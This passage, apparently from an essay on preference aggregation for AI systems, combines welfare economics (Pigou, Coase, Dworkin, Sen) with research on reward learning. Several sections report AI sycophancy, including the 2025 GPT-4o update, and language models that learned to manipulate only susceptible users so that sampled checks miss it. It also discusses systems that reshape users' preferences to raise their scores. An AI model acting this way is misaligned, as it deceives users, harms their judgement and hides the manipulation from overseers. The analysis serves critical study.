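The objection doesn't apply in every case. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more for identical electricity has probably made a mistake, because price ranks the options objectively. Purification also has a more modest use. Daniel Hausman holds that satisfied preferences are only evidence of welfare, so correcting them means improving the evidence. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to him, *'On the Econ within'*, that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise.

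*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without the psychologically implausible inner agent. It relies instead on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how they formed. But a student could make her valuations of the mug coherent by setting both at $3 or both at $7, and coherence alone gives her no reason to prefer one to the other.

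### Why behaviour can't separate wants from mistakes

Machine learning researchers met the same problem when they tried to infer people's goals from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two components. Her reward function R says how much she values each action in each situation. Her planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and contains all her biases and limitations. An observer sees only the behaviour π, so he has one equation with two unknowns:

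p(R) = π.

Suppose Chloe always picks the more flattering of two replies. She may value flattery and choose well. She may dislike it and reliably choose the reply that is worse for her. Or she may not care, and pick it by reflex. All three explanations predict the same choices, so we can't tell which is true by watching her for longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't single out the true account of Chloe's behaviour. They measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces its planner and reward function. Any program that contains the true pair can also generate her behaviour, by running the planner on the reward. A few extra lines turn that behaviour into the reflex account, or into one on which she wants exactly whatever she does. These empty accounts are therefore about as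 short as any account can be. The perverse account, on which she always picks what she likes least, is barely longer than the true one, because it only adds a minus sign to the reward and another to the planner's response to it.

A realistic account is probably longer, because it has to record how strong each bias is in each setting. For example, an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that a realistic account is longer is a conjecture, and program length depends on the programming language. But the proof that the empty accounts are nearly as short as possible holds for any language that can express a few basic operations briefly, and that is enough to show that simplicity can't be relied on to find the true pair.

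Yet people judge one another's mistakes every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational, which they call normative assumptions. One such assumption, built into the Bradley–Terry model, is that choices follow utility except for symmetric noise. This rules out the reflex and perverse accounts, but it also rules out systematic error. If users pick flattering replies 70 per cent of the time because flattery is briefly pleasant, the reward model scores flattery higher by log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, and more data only makes the developer more confident in that number.

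A designer can assume a particular bias instead. If he supposes that Chloe is present-biased and otherwise rational, he can estimate b by comparing what she chooses in advance with what she chooses on the night. Her preferences and the size of her bias then both follow from the data. But this assumes that her advance choices show what is good for her. Someone who thinks that people can only appreciate a pleasure when it is in front of them would fit the same choices and conclude that her advance choices are the mistaken ones.

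Looking at how a person decides may help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls in a poker game against Bob. She may have calculated from the cards that she will win his money, or judged from his manner that he will win, which would please her because she hopes to seduce him. Her action is the same in both cases, but the calculations differ. To tell which one she performed, an observer must already know which signals in her brain stand for cards and which for Bob. Asking her also requires an assumption, because her answer is also behaviour, and she could have many reasons for giving it. Trusting a considered answer seems more reasonable than trusting a click, but we can't learn that from the click.

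### Engagement and stated preferences on Twitter

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared these two kinds of evidence on Twitter. Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by how likely a user was to engage with them, for example by replying, retweeting or lingering for at least two minutes. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers also fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

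The table gives the difference between the algorithm's selection and the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
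| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. But users said they wanted the tweets it chose only slightly more than those they would have seen without it, and they wanted its political tweets less. This is good evidence that engagement is a poor proxy for stated preferences. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm made users worse off, since they still preferred its selection overall and it left them both happier and angrier.

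Milli and colleagues then re-ranked about twenty tweets for each person by her stated preferences and kept the top ten. These tweets contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's selection. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostile content fell sharply without showing readers more tweets from their own side. That improvement comes from a value the researchers added, since the users had rated the tied tweets equally.

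The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and half of the small pool were tweets the algorithm had already picked. The study also covers a single moment, so it can't show what happens when writers adapt to what the algorithm rewards. A more basic difficulty is that someone may say she wants less outrage because she would like to be the sort of person who does. On Bernheim and Rangel's criterion, scrolling and answering a survey are two conditions, and where they conflict, P* doesn't rank the options. Milli and colleagues treat the survey as more reflective, which is plausible but is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe.

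### Approval and flattery

A thumbs-up is more deliberate than a click, but it can also mislead. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

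OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in a comparison test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy and released the model anyway. The company's explanation is credible, partly because it is unflattering to the company. But OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that removed the thumbs data and kept everything else the same, so nobody outside can tell how much of the change that data caused.

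Experiments show that the conflict between approval and benefit extends beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained on those ratings would have chosen the sycophantic model. The experiments measured intentions soon after a conversation, so they don't show whether people later acted on those intentions or came to regret the advice.

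*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential. Although differences in topic may have affected the ratings, the correlation still gives reason to doubt that users will mark down replies that undermine their own judgement.

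### Systems that change the preferences they are scored on

A system that talks to Chloe for months can change her preferences as well as misread them, and its score then depends on preferences it produced. Suppose she would rate an honest assistant at 70 every week. She would rate a flattering one at 50 in the first week, then get used to it and rate it at 90 every week after that. Over ten weeks, the honest assistant would collect 700 points and the flattering one 860, although the flattering one would collect only 500 by the standards she started with.

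*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that training methods that treat preferences as fixed can reward this sort of influence even if no designer intends it. Judging the system by her initial preferences removes the incentive, but it would also penalize an assistant that helped her come to enjoy difficult music. Judging it by her final preferences rewards whatever change makes her easiest to please. Requiring approval from both sets of preferences could rule out almost any change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment for people whose preferences change and find that each either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious. Training a system to look only one reply ahead helps somewhat, because it then gains nothing from changing her tastes for the sake of later rewards. But such a system also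 can't plan a course of lessons, and it may still change her by accident.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest a test for illegitimate influence. A system overrides someone's preferences if it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves those preferences badly. This test separates informative advertising from manipulative advertising, but only if we already know what she wanted. An awkward consequence is that if someone isn't fully rational, leaving her alone also serves her preferences badly, so a system that maximises their satisfaction has a reason to take control away from her.

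Uncertainty about Chloe's preferences can make matters worse. Suppose that leaving her alone is worth 50 points. Giving her a craving that is easy to satisfy is worth 100 points if the craving counts as a genuine preference and 48 if it does not. If the system assigns a probability of 5 per cent to the craving counting as genuine, the expected value of creating it is 0.95 × 48 + 0.05 × 100, or 50.6, so the system creates it.

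Average feedback may not reveal that a system manipulates some of its users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom rewarded manipulative replies. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with the others. A developer who checks a random sample of conversations could therefore find almost nothing wrong, and the system may learn to give its worst treatment to the people whose ratings are the least reliable evidence of their welfare. Because the users were simulated and the training was deliberately simple, the result doesn't show how often this happens in deployed systems.

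## People affected who are not in the data, and preferences about other people

Even users whom a system manipulates supply some evidence about their own lives, but many other people it affects supply none because they neither use the system nor judge its replies. Suppose that under policy B the assistant stays fast by asking volunteers on a public forum to check its translations for Chloe. Dan, who moderates the forum, doesn't use the assistant, but under B he spends his evenings deleting its posts.

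| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Chloe together | 200 | 205 | 100 |
| Dan | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Total for all four | 260 | 225 | 160 |

B has the highest total among the users, but A wins by 35 points once Dan counts. B's total of 205 is correct for the three users, but the policy affects four people, and more data from the three would only make the designer surer of a total that omits Dan. Leaving him out amounts to giving him a weight of zero in Harsanyi's weighted sum. If his weight is w, the totals for A and B are 200 + 60w and 205 + 20w, so A wins whenever w is above 1/8. To choose A, the designer only needs to judge that a point of Dan's is worth more than an eighth of a point of the users', not exactly how much it is worth.

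### Pigou's tax and Coase's bargain

Economists call B's effect on Dan an externality, meaning an effect on someone whose interests the decision-maker did not count. The word came later, but Pigou gave the classic analysis in *The Economics of Welfare*, where he compared what an activity yields to the people who pay for it with what it yields to society. For example, sparks from a railway engine may set fire to woods beside the line. If the company doesn't have to pay for the trees, it will run more trains than it should. Pigou's remedy was to tax activities that harm others and subsidize those that benefit them. If the three users had to give up 40 points for choosing B, its value to them would fall to 165 and they would choose A.

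In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), Ronald Coase replied that this treats one side as the cause of a problem that both sides create. He discussed an English case in which a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor who had built a consulting room next to it. Stopping the machinery would help the doctor and harm the confectioner. Coase argued that if the two could bargain at no cost, the machinery would run only if it was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor. The court's ruling would determine who had to pay whom, but not whether the machinery ran.

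The same reasoning applies to Dan if everyone would pay £2 per rating point. Moving from B to A is worth £90 each to Ana and Ben and £80 to Dan, and it costs Chloe £190. If the users have the right to choose B, Dan can add £10 to Ana's and Ben's £180 to buy Chloe's consent to A. If Dan has the right to an undisturbed forum, the users must pay him £80 for B, but as a group they value B only £10 more than A. They end up with A in both cases.

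Coase knew that bargaining usually involves transaction costs, and much of his article is about their effects. Dan would have to find out why the posts keep coming, organise the other moderators and negotiate with a company that has millions of users. He won't, so the developer's objective determines the outcome. But Coase's point that harm runs both ways still holds. Chloe loses 95 points if B is ruled out, and Dan's being an outsider doesn't show that his 40 should outweigh her loss. He prevails in the table because Ana and Ben also gain from the move.

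### Why feedback misses outsiders

A reward model can learn about Dan only through people who compare outputs. Chloe sees a quick, accurate answer and approves of it. An annotator who judges the same answer doesn't see the forum. If asking volunteers makes answers better, training will reward the assistant for asking them more often. The users' preferences could include some concern for Dan, but only if they knew about him and cared. If each of the three took two points off B for his sake, its total would fall to 199 and A would win.

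In a 2023 working paper, the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues measured a large effect of this kind for social media. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. If everyone else stayed on the platform, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid $28 and $10 to have everyone leave, themselves included, and students without accounts would have paid $67 and $39. A developer who looked only at what users would demand for leaving would conclude that both products make them better off, because that price is for leaving while everyone else stays. Some of the students without accounts may feel left out, which is a harm to them, but others may just think that their classmates waste too much time.

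A social media site may contribute to violence against people whose injuries do not appear in any user's engagement data. Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany. When hostile posts about refugees became more common on Facebook, attacks rose more in towns where more people used the site. This link weakened during Facebook and internet outages, which makes it more credible that Facebook contributed to the violence. The outages don't show how much the ranking algorithm contributed, as opposed to people simply being able to post there.

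With language models, the affected person missing from the data is often someone the user is talking about. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in experiments that flattering models made people less willing to repair a relationship, but they collected ratings only from the people who had consulted the models. They also found that models endorsed users' actions even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone, who had no way to rate the response.

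Readers of machine-written text can also be affected without appearing in the data. *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, an article on the French technology news site Clubic, reports a case from Anthropic's September 2026 review of misuse. A French advertising company had Claude write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles, in about twenty languages, for some 70 fake news sites. Nobody knows how many readers the operation misled. The customer presumably got what it wanted, and ordinary feedback would record its satisfaction but not the effect on readers.

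### Counting preferences about others

Relying on users' concern for Dan means counting what Ronald Dworkin called external preferences. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he distinguished a person's preferences about her own goods and opportunities from her preferences about what other people get. He thought that counting the second kind corrupts utilitarianism because it violates the principle that each person counts for one. Suppose a town is choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. Each swimmer then has her admirers' preferences counted in her favour as well as her own. In the same way, if the sum includes Dan's welfare and the users also deduct six points on his behalf, his loss of 40 counts as 46, while the same loss to a moderator whom nobody likes counts as 40.

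The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected in 1979 that nothing here is counted twice. The swimmer's preference and the admirer's each count once, and ignoring the admirer's would mean counting him for less than one. Hart is right about the arithmetic, but Dworkin has a better argument, which concerns the content of the preferences. If some voters want black patients' interests to count for less than white patients', a procedure that adds up those wishes gives weight to a view that denies the equality the procedure is supposed to rest on. This is a strong reason to exclude preferences based on contempt, but a much weaker reason to exclude those based on admiration for athletes.

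In 1977 Harsanyi excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from his social welfare function. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so it can't require anyone to help satisfy ill will. A malicious person's other preferences still count. In a later essay he excluded all external preferences.

Suppose 10 of Chloe's 95 points for B are pleasure at seeing Ana and Ben miss out on A. Without those points, she rates B at 85, B's total among the three users falls to 195, and A wins. Removing her spite would change the winner as long as it accounted for more than five points.

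A hedonist can object that Chloe's pleasure makes her life go better for her, whatever its source. On that view, a designer who removes it is making a moral decision not to promote part of her welfare, rather than correcting the measure of it, and should say so. A utilitarian might prefer to leave everything in and trust that victims usually lose more than spiteful people gain. But this can fail when an assistant has many users. If 100,000 of them each get a hundredth of a point of amusement from a humiliating picture of a real person, they gain 1,000 points in total, which is more than the person pictured can lose on a 100-point scale.

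Spite is also hard to identify. With a choice precision of 0.05 per point, Chloe picks B over A about 99.1 per cent of the time if her rating is 95 and 98.6 per cent if it is 85, but a designer can't infer her motives from either figure. If Ana and Ben have got their way for years, her apparent malice could be relief at being treated as an equal for once. The designer could ask her, but would learn only what she is willing to admit.

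Range normalisation can undo even a correct filter if it is applied afterwards. Ana and Ben also miss A under policy C, so the same 10 points should come off Chloe's rating of C, which leaves her ratings of A, B and C at 0, 85 and 90. If the software then normalises the range, her rating of C goes back up to 100 and her rating of B rises to 94.4. B's total is then 204.4, and B wins again. To avoid this, the designer has to fix the scale before filtering.

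Excluding all external preferences, including friendly ones, would remove spite without anyone having to judge motives, but in some applications it would also discard most of the data. In one dataset that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney, given facts such as how long each had waited and how many years of life each would gain. The respondents were choosing for strangers, so the utilities fitted to their answers represent external preferences, and excluding those would remove all the utilities from this dataset. The reported welfare losses are losses to the respondents' wishes and do not include any patient's welfare. As with the heart-transplant weights, it seems more sensible to count such answers as votes and get the patients' gains from medical evidence.

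### Sen's liberal paradox

Preferences about other people also create problems for rules that don't add up people's welfare. In 1970 Amartya Sen proved that no rule for ranking social outcomes can always respect both unanimous preferences and a minimum of personal liberty. His liberty condition requires only that at least two people each have the final say over one pair of outcomes, such as two that differ only in what that person reads.

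Sen's example has one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, a prude and a man he called Lewd. The prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like it even more if the prude had to.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

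The proof takes three comparisons:

1. Whether the prude reads the book or nobody does is the prude's business, so "nobody reads" ranks above "prude reads".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads".
3. Both men prefer "prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by the Pareto principle it ranks higher.

Each option now ranks below another, so none is best. Summing utilities avoids this cycle by giving up liberty. If the two men rate their best, middle and worst options at 100, 60 and 0, the totals are 160 for "prude reads", 100 for "nobody reads" and 60 for "lewd reads". A system that maximised the sum would have the prude read the book, even though he is the only one who doesn't want to.

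Filtering works well here. If only each man's preference about his own reading counts, Lewd reads the book, the prude doesn't, and both of the preferences that count are satisfied. Sen concluded that even a unanimous preference may not deserve to count, depending on the reasons behind it. Others have replied that the two could make a deal in which Lewd gives up the book on condition that the prude reads it. But somebody would then have to check that the prude was reading it, which is hard to reconcile with protecting personal liberty.

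The paradox limits what personalisation can achieve in an assistant. Giving Ana and Chloe different replies avoids a conflict only if neither minds what the other receives. If the objective includes preferences about other people's replies, any user's settings can depend on what others want, and a majority's distaste for what Chloe reads could change the answers she gets in her own conversations.

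### Asking more people, and pricing harm

A developer can bring Dan into the data by recruiting annotators who don't use the assistant and showing them the forum posts as well as the reply to Chloe. The makeup of the sample then determines how much weight each group's preferences get. If equal numbers of users share the preferences of Ana, Ben and Chloe, A wins only if the sample contains more than one Dan for every 24 users. Whoever draws the sample therefore has to know how many moderators the assistant disturbs. A random sample of the public would reflect that number only if it were large enough to include those moderators, and most of its other members would be expressing external preferences about a forum they had never visited.

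Young children, animals and people not yet born can't be annotators, so someone must decide whether they count and who speaks for them. Even the Pareto criterion, which seems to need no weights, depends on that decision. Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, makes the decision explicit with a number μ between 0 and 1 that an institution assigns to each person or AI system. Pareto comparisons then cover only those whose μ is above zero. If Dan's μ is zero, any policy that all three users prefer counts as an improvement, even if it harms him.

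The alternative to collecting Dan's preferences is to estimate the harm and subtract it, as Pigou would have. The objective becomes

users' total − λ · estimated harm to others.

If Dan loses 40 from B, A wins when λ is above 1/8. The estimate of Dan's loss could come from moderators' working hours, but someone must still choose λ, the number of users' points that one point of harm cancels out. The developer can instead set a limit on harm, which then determines λ. In Safe RLHF, which Josef Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, annotators judge helpfulness and harmfulness separately, and the developer fits one model to each set of judgements. Training raises the helpfulness score subject to a limit on the average harmfulness score, and λ increases for as long as that average is above the limit. After three rounds, the share of harmful replies on the researchers' test prompts fell from 53 per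 cent to about 2. However, the harm model learns what annotators recognise as harmful in a text, so it may miss the harm done by a polite question on a forum.

Limits on average harm also permit some of what they are meant to prevent. If Dan's expected rating must be at least 50, the best policy for the users is to choose B a quarter of the time. A rule against posting without a moderator's permission would be stricter. It needs no measure of anyone's welfare, and Coase's bargain remains possible because Dan could still agree to some posts, perhaps in return for help with the forum. But the rule protects Dan from a trivial nuisance as firmly as from a serious one, however much the users would gain. Whoever writes the rule has in effect set a very large penalty for breaking it.

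### What one participant costs another

Wojtowicz and colleagues use the word externality for a different effect, the one that including a person's data has on the other participants. They define the participation externality of person n on person m as

Γ(n, m) = m's welfare when the system trains on everyone − m's welfare when it trains on everyone except n.

Suppose the designer learns the ratings exactly and maximises their sum. With all three users in the data, B wins. Without Chloe, A would win by 200 to 110, so her participation externality is −45 on Ana and −45 on Ben. B would still win if only Ana or only Ben were missing, so each of their externalities is zero. If Dan joins the other three, the choice switches from B to A. Ana and Ben gain 45 each and Chloe loses 95, so his effect on the others totals −5. Wojtowicz and colleagues compare participation externality to the pivot payment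 in mechanism design, which would charge Dan five points for changing the result.

Ana and Ben lose 90 points because the designer counts Chloe's preferences too, so the negative number doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. If nobody's participation could change the system's choices, those choices would not depend on anyone's preferences. The measure covers only people whose preferences the designer has estimated, so it leaves out B's effect on Dan before he joins.

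Participation externalities could work against those who most need protection if a developer used them carelessly. When Wojtowicz and colleagues guarantee every annotator a minimum level of welfare, the few people who need the guarantee have strongly negative effects on everyone else. A developer who removed the annotators with the worst participation externalities would therefore remove exactly these people.

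The paper also suggests limiting how much one person's wishes can lower other people's welfare. For each person n, the average welfare of everyone else may not fall more than a tolerance b below its level under some reference policy. This limit gives relatively less weight to people whose wishes greatly lower the welfare of others, whereas a floor gives more weight to people who would otherwise suffer. Which policies pass depends heavily on the reference. If it is A, the limit rules out B unless b is at least 45, because B lowers the average for Ana and Ben from 100 to 55. If the reference is a policy drawn at random, B passes even with b at zero, but A fails unless b is at least 8.3, because Ben and Chloe average 50 under A and 58.3 under the random draw.

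Estimates for individuals can also change substantially with the assumed form of utility. Wojtowicz and colleagues recalculated the participation externalities after allowing utility to be nonlinear in each feature. For the kidney choices, where each person had answered hundreds of questions, the new estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the old ones. For language-model replies, the correlation was 0.47, which is too low to justify telling a particular annotator how much worse off her participation makes the others.

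They acknowledge that weights, floors and tolerances concentrate power in whoever sets them, and they leave open who that should be. They add that pooled RLHF already assigns weights through the choice of annotators. Dan's weight of zero is an example, though probably nobody chose it on purpose.

### Written instructions about third parties

Developers of chat assistants also write down how their models should treat third parties. In *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document that Anthropic uses in training, "principals" are those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts: Anthropic itself, businesses that build on the model, and users. Claude should also give weight to third parties' interests, but not to their instructions. Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect others.

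If Claude negotiates for Ana against Dan, it should be honest and considerate towards Dan but should not represent his interests, so it does not give everyone's interests equal weight. A utilitarian can accept this role if Dan has his own negotiator, just as clients accept that the other side has a lawyer, but it is harder to defend if Dan has nobody to negotiate for him.

For possible harms, Anthropic lists considerations that bear on how much they matter:

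- how likely the harm is, how severe, and whether it can be reversed
- how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are
- whether they consented
- whether the harm would have happened anyway
- whether Claude causes it directly or helps someone else who does

Anthropic generally treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that another person freely commits with Claude's help, and holds Claude to a higher standard for things nobody asked it to do. The harms it considers include harm to non-human beings and to society, as well as legal and reputational harm to Anthropic.

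Under policy B, the assistant disturbs Dan directly, without his consent and without Chloe asking it to use the forum, all of which counts against B. But the harm is mild and reversible, and Chloe's benefit is large. Anthropic gives no numbers for weighing these considerations and says that it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. Its approach can therefore cover cases that no annotator has seen, but two careful readers could disagree about B and have no stated weights to settle the disagreement.

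OpenAI calls its *Model Spec* its formal framework for model behaviour (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The version of 27 October 2025 sets three goals: to deploy models that empower developers and users, to prevent "serious harm to users or others", and to protect the company from legal and reputational damage. OpenAI expects these goals to conflict and resolves the conflicts through a chain of command, which ranks instructions by their source. Dan gives no instructions, so his protection depends on the rules at the top of the chain. Evenings spent deleting posts may not count as "serious harm", so the second goal may not cover him.

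Some written rules leave less to judgement. According to Clubic, Anthropic's usage policy will forbid fake reviews and fake news sites from 12 November 2026. The policy keeps existing requirements for recommendations by Claude that affect someone's health or finances. A qualified person must be able to review them, and the person affected must know that an AI was involved. The new policy will also forbid prolonged and pointless cruelty towards the models, although Anthropic regards their moral status as deeply uncertain. A prohibition can protect a being that may have interests without anyone having to assign those interests a numerical value.

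In all these documents, the company chooses the considerations and training turns them into behaviour. Both companies warn that their models don't yet fully match these documents. Only tests could show whether Claude would leave Dan's forum alone, and they would have to cover the forum as well as the conversation.
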